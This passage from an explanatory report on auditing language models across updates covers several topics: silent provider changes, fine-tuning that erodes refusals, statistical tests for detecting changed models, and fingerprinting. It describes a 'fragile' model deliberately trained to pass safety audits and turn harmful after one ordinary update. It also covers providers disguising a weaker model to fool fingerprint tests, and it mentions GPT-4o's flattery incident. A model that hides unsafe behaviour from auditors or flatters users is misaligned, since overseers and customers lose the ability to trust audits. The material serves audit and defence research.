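|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| o4-mini: more flagged content | until 6 June 2025 | under 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wrong servers (Anthropic's own platform) | 5 August–16 September 2025 | 42 |
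| Claude: stray characters | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5: discarded words | 25 or 26 August–4 September 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| GPT-5.2: shorter extended thinking | 10 January–4 February 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 |

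Four of the nine lasted at least two weeks. One of those was partly deliberate, since Anthropic accepted slightly lower quality from less reasoning to get faster answers. It told users about the change and reversed it after they objected. The loss of earlier reasoning came from a programming error that had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic released the instruction to be brief after weeks of internal testing, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set. None of these three changes affected customers who called the models from their own software, so an auditor testing that way would have missed them.

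Users played a large part in exposing the faults. InfoQ (2026) describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 files from Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code, which broadly matched the symptoms that Anthropic later explained. But complaints are slow to reveal a fault that is rare or intermittent. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

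OpenAI and Anthropic were already using staged releases when two of the worst failures occurred. OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, and the people in it liked the flattering model. Anthropic released its changes to small groups in 2025 and still missed the serving faults. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable. These steps give a developer more time to notice a fault, but it still has to measure something that the fault affects.

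The dates in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because they cover only faults that someone noticed and the company disclosed. Users can see Thai characters in an English answer, but a founder who receives a low offer from a simulated investor cannot see what the same model would have offered a Harvard graduate, and so has no reason to complain. Neither a small first group of users nor a large number of them is likely to report such a bias unless someone compares the answers systematically.

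## Fine-tuning experiments on whether safety survives an update

An outsider who audits a commercial chatbot twice can see whether its answers have changed, but rarely knows what the company did in between. Researchers who control a model's weights can make one known change and test the model before and after. They usually study fine-tuning, in which a developer or customer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, for example to turn a general chatbot into a medical assistant.

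Evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training dates from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful request.

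More surprisingly, fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, also weakened both models' refusals, though less than harmful data did. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

Both models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data from up to five fields. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned versions refused less often than the originals. The table gives the percentage-point change in average refusal rate across seven safety tests.

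| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General (Dolly) | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on programming data removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals but left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged, so an auditor can't predict the damage from the kind of data alone. Two auditors using different tests could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in the HarmBench collection but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

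A general safety test can also miss the harm that matters for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers that cited protected attributes, such as sex or religion, to justify a loan decision rose from 67% to 96%. Seth and colleagues also describe a collapse in its refusals of unfair lending requests, although the rate was already low and fell from 8% to zero.

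### Scores that depend on the random seed

Each figure in the table above comes from a single fine-tuning run, and a second run might have given a different one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, and repeated every run five times. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then sent each version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

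After four passes through the Dolly data, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. All copies received the same questions, so the gap must come from the seed and from the randomness in the models' answers. If a developer reported that a new safety method had cut the rate from 82% to 73%, the drop might be due only to a different seed.

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made both open models substantially more harmful whichever seed they used, though the size of the increase varied. Even a single fine-tuned model did not always behave the same way. When asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama refused the first time and produced racist abuse the second. An auditor who sends each request only once can miss such an answer.

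To separate the effect of new content from that of the training process, the researchers had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage than fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers, so the content or format of the new data seems to matter more than the act of retraining.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning on the same data. OpenAI's training log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers infer that the company adds its own protections, but they could not see what these were. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for "political campaigning", almost certainly because ten of the requests asked for political persuasion. They continued without those ten. An auditor who uses an ordinary customer account could lose part of her test in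 the same way.

### Why testing a model cannot guarantee its next version

These experiments measured what happened to particular models. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that tests which look only at a model's inputs and outputs before an update cannot guarantee its behaviour afterwards.

They start from a list of forbidden answers, such as bomb-making instructions. A model is *statically aligned* if it gives none of these answers. It is *robust* to an update if this remains true after one step of training on a given set of examples, however large the step. The theorem shows that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that an auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot certify robustness, even if she can ask unlimited questions. Both results hold for any forbidden answers and any training examples, apart from special cases excluded by mild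 mathematical conditions.

Models with different weights can give identical answers and yet respond differently to training. For example, a hypothetical model with only two weights multiplies its input *x* by each in turn, so its output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. In one version, both weights are 1. In another, *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1. Both versions return *x* for every input, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their answers.

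Now train each version for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the desired output is 2. Both currently answer 1, so the error is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

*w*₁ + 0.1*w*₂ and *w*₂ + 0.1*w*₁.

In the first version both weights become 1.1, and the answer to the input 1 rises to 1.21. In the second, they become 10.01 and 1.1, and the answer jumps to 11.01.

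Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer of a neural network, which they split into two tables of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂. They multiply one by a matrix *A* and the other by its inverse, which cancel out:

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*A**W*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁.

The choice of *A* leaves the network's answers unchanged but determines how it reacts to training. A suitable choice can make the updated network give a forbidden answer to a chosen question. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide this way can provably grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters, so larger models have room for more of them.

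The theorem covers only tests made before the update, so an auditor can still re-test the new version. The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor who has the weights and can run a trial update on a copy.

### Building the fragile model

To show that a language model could behave this way, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to be safe until someone updated them. Training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss, *L*, which is small when the model gives the desired answers. Their loss had two parts:

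*L*(θ; safe answers) + *L*(θ′; unsafe answers), where θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(θ; harmless examples).

The first part rewards the present model for refusing harmful requests. For the second, the researchers calculate θ′, the weights the model would have after one training step of size η on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, and reward that future model for complying. Repeating this many times produces a model that refuses now but would comply after one ordinary training step. The exact calculation takes too much computation for a large model, so they use an approximation.

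They tested the results on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests they had not used in training. The table gives the share of answers an automatic judge rated safe, before and after one step on harmless data.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
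| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so an auditor choosing between them would probably have picked the wrong one. The trigger was fairly broad. The researchers had built the models with Alpaca, but fine-tuning on Dolly also caused the loss of safety, while school mathematics had little effect. The method failed when the researchers made the training step ten times smaller, because the resulting models either failed the safety tests from the start or did not change after the update.

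A constructed model like this proves that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The original models in the table lost little or no safety after the same updates, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. They leave open whether milder forms arise by accident. The clearer danger is that a supplier could build such a model on purpose, have it audited and then sell it to customers who will fine-tune it.

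A more thorough test might still detect the fragile language models because, unlike the networks in the proof, they do not give exactly the same answers as safe ones. The researchers reply that a builder could add the questions from any fixed test to the safe part of the training data. A builder could not do this with hidden questions, but secrecy may not be enough, since the fragile models passed AdvBench without having trained on it.

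### Drift of known strength

Auditors are more likely to encounter a modest change than a deliberate trap, so they need to know how small a change their tests can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) approached this the way one checks a laboratory scale, by weighing objects of known weight. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction.

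Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. To produce changes of known strength, Kaplan varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all, and kept the rest correct. Because any fine-tuning may change a model, the comparison model was the one fine-tuned only on correct answers. In an unplanned comparison, fine-tuning on correct answers alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points, much as Qi and colleagues would have predicted.

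The main test measured self-interest with 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more money, access or influence than its task required. Two other tests, of similar or smaller size, covered acceptance of human control and refusal of harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on the self-interest test. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. Llama does not have this feature.

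| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. Even about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning hid most of the change in this version. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a selfish answer and then concealing it. Reasoning may have hidden the change because the medical examples contained none, so they mainly affected how the model answers directly.

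An auditor who tests only the default setting could therefore pass a model that becomes much less safe when someone turns its reasoning down. Companies change this setting, as OpenAI did when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. An operator who wants faster or cheaper answers may switch reasoning off.

### How much of the drift was noise?

To measure chance variation, Kaplan had every version answer every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so any difference between them was noise. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 points. In two of the 40, the difference looked statistically significant, as expected with a 5% false positive rate.

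Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of it, so an auditor would gain more from extra questions than from a better classifier. Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each test would detect four times out of five. This is 2.8 standard errors, and halving it takes four times as many questions. It was about 3 points on self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the test of harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points.

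Running an unchanged model on a different server could also move its score by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the smallest change the most precise test could detect. For an auditor who can't control which server handles her requests, a difference of that size is weak evidence that the model has changed. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed gave results that agreed within their margins of error, but Kaplan had only three such pairs, all from two small models. The study did not test any updates by commercial providers.

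### Why one overall score missed the change

Kaplan chose the tests of self-interest and human control after a preliminary run that covered seven tendencies, including honesty and flattery. In that run, the share of acceptable answers from the fully harmful version of Qwen fell by 2.6 points overall (95% range from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4), so an auditor who reported that score would have found no clear change. Yet the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on human control, although the human control result was borderline.

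The average hid these falls because it also included tendencies that had barely moved or might have improved. If all seven tendencies count equally and the other five stay the same, falls of 18 and 16 points lower the average by (18 + 16)/7, or just under 5 points. The margin of error in the preliminary run was about 5 points in either direction.

When a study reports seven tendencies separately, the largest change may be large partly by luck. Kaplan therefore retested the two tendencies with newly written questions. Self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18, which was still a clear drop. The fall on human control with reasoning on did not hold up reliably.

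Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, which Bakman and colleagues want auditors to use alongside answers. These readings rose steadily with the dose and revealed the change that Qwen's reasoning had hidden. However, fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. An auditor with only the internal readings could tell that the model had been changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

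### Updates that preserve what the auditor measured

All these experiments look for updates that spoil an audit result. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work in the other direction and ask which updates would leave the result true. Their theory mainly concerns systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite someone to an interview. The property they study most closely is statistical parity, the difference between the rates at which a system accepts two groups:

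gap = |P(accepted, given group 1) − P(accepted, given group 2)|.

A gap of zero means both groups have the same acceptance rate. An update can change many individual decisions without changing the gap. Suppose five women and five men, each group numbered 1 to 5, apply for a job.

| System | Women accepted | Men accepted | Rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
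| Second | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| Third | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 40% and 60% | 20 points |

The first and second systems disagree about eight of the ten applicants, but an audit of statistical parity gives the same result for both. If the auditor certified only the gap, the company could replace one with the other and the certificate would still be true, even though the second system might reject the best candidates. The third system shows that the formula also ignores which group does better, so an update that reverses the advantage still counts as preserving the property.

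In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the company tells the auditor which models it may switch to, a set they call the strategic class. The auditor then looks for the models in this class whose gap matches the current system's, or comes as close as the class allows. The models that match within a chosen tolerance form the *prospect class*, the updates the company could make without invalidating the audit result.

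A strategic class is *weakly auditable* if, for any tolerance and any accepted risk of error, an auditor can find one suitable replacement from a limited number of the present system's decisions. It is *strongly auditable* if she can find the whole prospect class, which is every model that matches within the tolerance and no others. A company that has already chosen its next model type may need only one suitable version, while one that wants freedom to make later changes would benefit from the full set.

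The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how varied the models in the strategic class are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For statistical parity, many of those labellings are equivalent. In a set of two women and one man, for example, accepting only the first woman gives the same acceptance rate for each group as accepting only the second. The *SP dimension* measures the variety that remains after merging equivalent labellings.

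The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, and a class is weakly auditable only if its SP dimension is finite. The number of decisions an audit requires grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, and halving the tolerance about quadruples that number. So checking fairness can be easier than working out how the whole system decides, but Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that the two tasks need similar amounts of data, up to constant factors.

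The guarantees can require many decisions because they must hold for any population. For a list of 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, their formula requires roughly 86,000 decisions. Their experiments used far fewer. They started with a simple statistical model and considered replacing it with a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and 0.8 points on data about students. These figures are hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the error for acceptable replacements stayed below 0.5 points.

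### What the auditor must be told

The theory is consistent with Bakman and colleagues because the auditor knows the possible replacements and can calculate their decisions before the company adopts one, so she does not have to predict the result of an unknown update. She needs a random sample of the present system's decisions and each person's group, but she does not need to know how the system works. The applicants must also remain similar, since the same model can have a different gap in a different population.

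Earlier work on manipulation-proof audits, which try to stop a company from changing its system after passing, required the new model to keep its answers on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu consider this too strict, because with enough audited cases the company could change almost nothing. Their approach gives the company more freedom but relies on it to disclose its plans. The version published in May 2026, *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, extends the framework to other properties, such as prediction error, though each still needs its own check.

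Ajarra and Basu suggest applying their method to language models in the future, but an auditor could use it on a chatbot only if the provider first disclosed its planned replacements. Facchini could not find a record of even past changes to gpt-4.1. The method's guarantee no longer holds if a company changes its system without notice or switches to a model outside the declared set. The auditor then has to detect the change from the system's answers, for example with sequential tests, which look for a difference as new answers arrive.

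## Statistical tests that detect a changed model

An auditor who re-tests an unchanged system every month, using an ordinary test with a 5% false positive rate, has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. False alarms also become more likely within a single re-test if she checks the results after every batch of answers and stops as soon as the difference seems significant. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, propose a sequential test that keeps the probability of a false alarm over the whole run at or below the level she chose, even if she checks after every answer. Statisticians call this property anytime validity.

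### Betting that the model has changed

The auditor needs no more access than any paying customer has through the provider's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. She also needs answers from the version she audited, which she should save at the time because that version may disappear, as three of Facchini's four versions did.

A scoring program gives every answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1. This might be a toxicity rating, or simply 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Each prompt therefore yields two scores, *b* for the audited version's answer and *b*′ for today's. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the audited version and gives those scores higher values, always between −½ and ½. For the next prompt, the auditor calculates a betting score:

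*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

Here the tolerance ε is the amount of change she is willing to overlook. She starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by *S* after each prompt, so it grows if today's answers look less typical of the audited version. Once it reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate she accepts, she concludes that the behaviour has changed.

At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. If ε is zero and every prompt multiplies her wealth by 1.2, she crosses the threshold after 17 prompts, because 1.2¹⁶ is about 18.5 and 1.2¹⁷ is about 22.2. With ε = 0.1, she divides each factor by exp(0.1), about 1.105, so her wealth grows by only 8.6% per prompt and she needs 37 prompts.

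The guarantee holds because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If the model hasn't changed, *b* and *b*′ come from the same distribution, so φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) averages zero and the betting score averages 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a player who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This is true for any network that places each bet before receiving the scores. With a tolerance ε, the guarantee also covers small changes, because the game is still fair or unfavourable if φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) averages at most ε for every permitted network.

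Real evidence accumulates less steadily than in the example. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, and the two answers to each prompt are independent. On most prompts both answers are harmless, and the auditor's wealth stays the same. On 7.7% of prompts only the new answer is harmful, and on 3.7% only the old one is. Her best strategy is to stake 35% of her wealth on the new answer being worse, which multiplies her wealth by 1.35 when only the new answer is harmful and by 0.65 when only the old one is. With ε = 0, her wealth would take about 420 prompts on average to reach 20, and more if the network first had to learn how to bet.

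### Results on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral

Richter and colleagues tried the method on small versions of three open models: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety training, and saved ten versions along the way. They gave the original and altered versions prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and scored the answers with an automatic classifier. With α = 0.05, ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. Richter and colleagues describe similar results for Gemma and Mistral, but show them only as curves, without stating detection rates.

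False positives were measured by comparing two sets of answers from each original model. Over 24 runs per model, the betting test's false positive rate was 4.2% for Llama 3 and zero for Gemma and Mistral. Repeating a conventional test after every batch gave rates of 8.3% for Llama 3 and Gemma and zero for Mistral. Over all 72 runs, the betting test gave one false alarm and the conventional test gave four, too few to show how much the betting test helps in practice. The mathematical proof is better evidence that the betting test controls false positives.

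The choice of tolerance can decide the result. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, to the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompts. With small models, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. With larger models, the tolerance was far wider because the worked examples had a much bigger effect, raising Llama 3's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. The test then found no difference between Llama 3 without examples and a version of Aya that scored 0.123, so an auditor using that tolerance would have missed a score more than 50% higher.

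Aya was the better translator in both comparisons, so an alarm does not necessarily mean something has got worse. The auditor has to look at the scores to see which way they moved. The tolerance is easier to interpret for a yes-or-no score, because the distance can't exceed the difference between the two failure rates. Setting ε = 0.01 then tolerates any change in the failure rate of up to one percentage point.

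If she monitors a system for months, she must decide whether to carry her wealth over from one re-test to the next. With ε = 0.1, fifty prompts on which her bets break even reduce her wealth from 1 to 0.007. If the model then changes as in the earlier example, she needs 98 prompts to detect the change instead of 37. She could start again from 1 every month, but that would give her twelve chances a year to raise a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the risk for the whole year at 5%, but with ε = 0 and a factor of 1.2, she then needs 31 prompts instead of 17.

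*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same kind of accumulating evidence to monitor live services continuously. But monitoring doesn't help with behaviour that the auditor can't score, and Richter and colleagues name deception as a difficult case. Their test is also not designed to find backdoors, which make a model misbehave only in response to a rare trigger.

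### Comparing whole answers with a reference

The betting test looks for a change in one kind of behaviour. An auditor can instead ask whether a model's answers have changed in any way at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by comparing answers from a commercial service with answers from a trusted reference copy of the model. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on how similar the texts are:

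MMD² = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the service's answers and the reference answers come from the same model, an answer from the service resembles the reference answers as closely as they resemble one another, and the test result is close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published.

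A deviation does not prove deceit or harm, because the host may have quantized the model (stored its weights less precisely to save money), added a watermark or fine-tuned it. An outside auditor of a closed model has no copy of the weights, so she must use the developer's own service or saved answers as her reference. Saved answers can show that the service has changed since she collected them, but not that it was serving the right model then.

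The test also requires repeated answers to the same prompts, which a provider might notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the service ordinary-looking questions, each only once. They rank the service's answer among many answers from a reference copy of the model, by the probability the reference model assigns to the words. If the two models are the same, these ranks spread evenly from bottom to top. The method works only for open models, because the auditor has to run the reference copy herself.

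### One letter an hour

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (log-probabilities) along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes to a model. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request only one token in response.

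The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips. The researchers therefore take several readings on each occasion, average them for each token, and measure how much the averages have changed. To check whether chance could explain the change, they repeatedly shuffle the readings into two random groups. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

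The method was compared with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only tiny changes, such as one step of fine-tuning. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The yearly cost is calculated for an auditor who samples each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
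| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods, log-probabilities and the algebra questions, overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities is that they cost less. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

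Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, where customers might expect more stability. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the researchers missed.

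The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. The GPT-4.1 series did, and an hourly record might have shown whether and when gpt-4.1 changed between the two Septembers in Facchini's study. Providers can also withdraw access. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

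*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without log-probabilities by searching for prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two next tokens. Even a tiny change in the model can alter which token it picks, so the change can be detected from the answers alone. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints.

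### Fingerprints from numbers and tools

Fingerprinting is meant to identify which model is answering. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models to pick a random number, colour or city, or to flip a coin, because their choices are far from random. When Bruckner asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Ten such tasks in four languages gave a fingerprint for each of 165 models, at a total cost of $34.44.

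The auditor checks a service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted reference. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected genuine models and wrongly accepted others at that same rate. A shorter check of 240 one-word answers had an error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few cents.

An error rate of 7.3% is high for a test used to accuse a company of swapping its model. If 50 of 1,000 services had swapped their model, the full test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the alarms would be false. The fingerprint also varies between companies that host the same model, and Bruckner did not measure how much it drifts over months.

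In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead fingerprint a model by its choice of tools. They offer it several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. This fingerprint is less sensitive to system prompts that a host adds without telling customers. In 15 trials with unchanged weights and an added system prompt, model equality testing wrongly reported a different model ten times, the rank-based test eight times and the tool-choice test once. A system prompt of a single blank space was enough to cause this error in model equality testing for three of the five models.

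The tests differ in the access they need, which may matter more to an auditor than their price.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test of Richter and colleagues | Text, a scoring program and the audited version's answers | Hundreds of prompts |
| Model equality testing of Gao and colleagues | Text and a reference | $146 a year, hourly |
| Rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues | Text and her own copy of the model | One request per prompt, plus running the copy |
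| Log-probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities and earlier readings | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| One-word fingerprint of Bruckner | Text and a reference | A few cents at most |
| Tool-choice fingerprint of Wang and colleagues | Tool choices and a reference | Under $1 |

### A changed model and a changed property

Apart from the betting test, all these methods check whether the model has changed, but a change may not affect the property that the audit certified. For example, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

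Detecting a change in the model takes less work than detecting a change in its failure rate. Fine-tuning usually alters most of the weights, which affects even the response to "x". A single request can return up to 20 precise numbers, and nobody has to judge whether the answer was harmful. A test of the failure rate yields only one yes or no per request, and most of these results are the same in both rounds, so detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes about 6,700 requests per round.

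An auditor can therefore use the cheap test to decide when to repeat the expensive one, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. If the cheap test detects a shift, she should first take more readings to rule out a temporary disturbance on the provider's servers. If the shift persists, she should measure the audited property again. The 37 suspected changes correspond to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so this rule would have required less than one extra re-test a year for the average endpoint. A general benchmark would be unsuitable for the re-test. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), like Kaplan, found in *Test Before You Deploy* that targeted tests could reveal faults that overall scores missed.

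The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. If a system answers every prompt with the same probabilities as before, its failure rate must also be the same, but no test tries every prompt. A provider that relaxes its filter for questions about explosives may not change the response to the prompt "x". For the same reason, such a test could have missed the new filter that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5. Auditors therefore need to re-test the property from time to time, even if no alarm has gone off.

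Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the auditor certified. If she only wants to know whether a reseller has swapped the model, a test should not flag a hidden system prompt, and the tool-choice test doesn't. But if she certified the whole service, the new prompt is an update that could change the failure rate, so the alarm from model equality testing was correct.

### Imitated fingerprints and proof of the served model

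In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can also cheaply train a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in representative fingerprint tests, while keeping it useful for ordinary requests. A match is therefore weak evidence if the provider had a reason to cheat and knew how the test worked.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a small model cannot imitate a much larger one on everything, so an auditor with unlimited questions and a strong enough classifier would detect the substitution. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that a model trained to copy another's tool choices passed the test on tasks from its training but failed on new ones. However, Zhang and colleagues consider a provider that knows only what kind of questions to expect, not the exact ones, so new questions of a familiar kind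 may not be enough to expose the smaller model. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Cai and colleagues concluded that software-only methods are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

Secure hardware could show whether a model has changed without relying on the model's behaviour. A protected chip computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the loaded software or weights. The chip signs the digest with a key that the provider cannot extract, and the auditor compares the digest with that of the version she tested. A model that imitates the tested version would fail this check however well it answered, because its weights are different. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and the digest must also cover the system prompt and filters if her certificate depends on them.

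A cryptographic proof would let an auditor check that an answer came from particular weights without seeing them. These proofs are still slow to generate. Chauvin and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They describe another approach, TOPLOC, as much less demanding.

Either kind of evidence would have established whether OpenAI was still serving the same gpt-4.1 weights in Facchini's second September, but not whether a new version was still within the audit's limits. The auditor would therefore have to retest the model after any genuine update. Both kinds of evidence need the provider's cooperation, whereas a journalist or researcher can run most of the statistical tests with an ordinary customer account.

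## Volkswagen's emissions software and providers that recognise an audit

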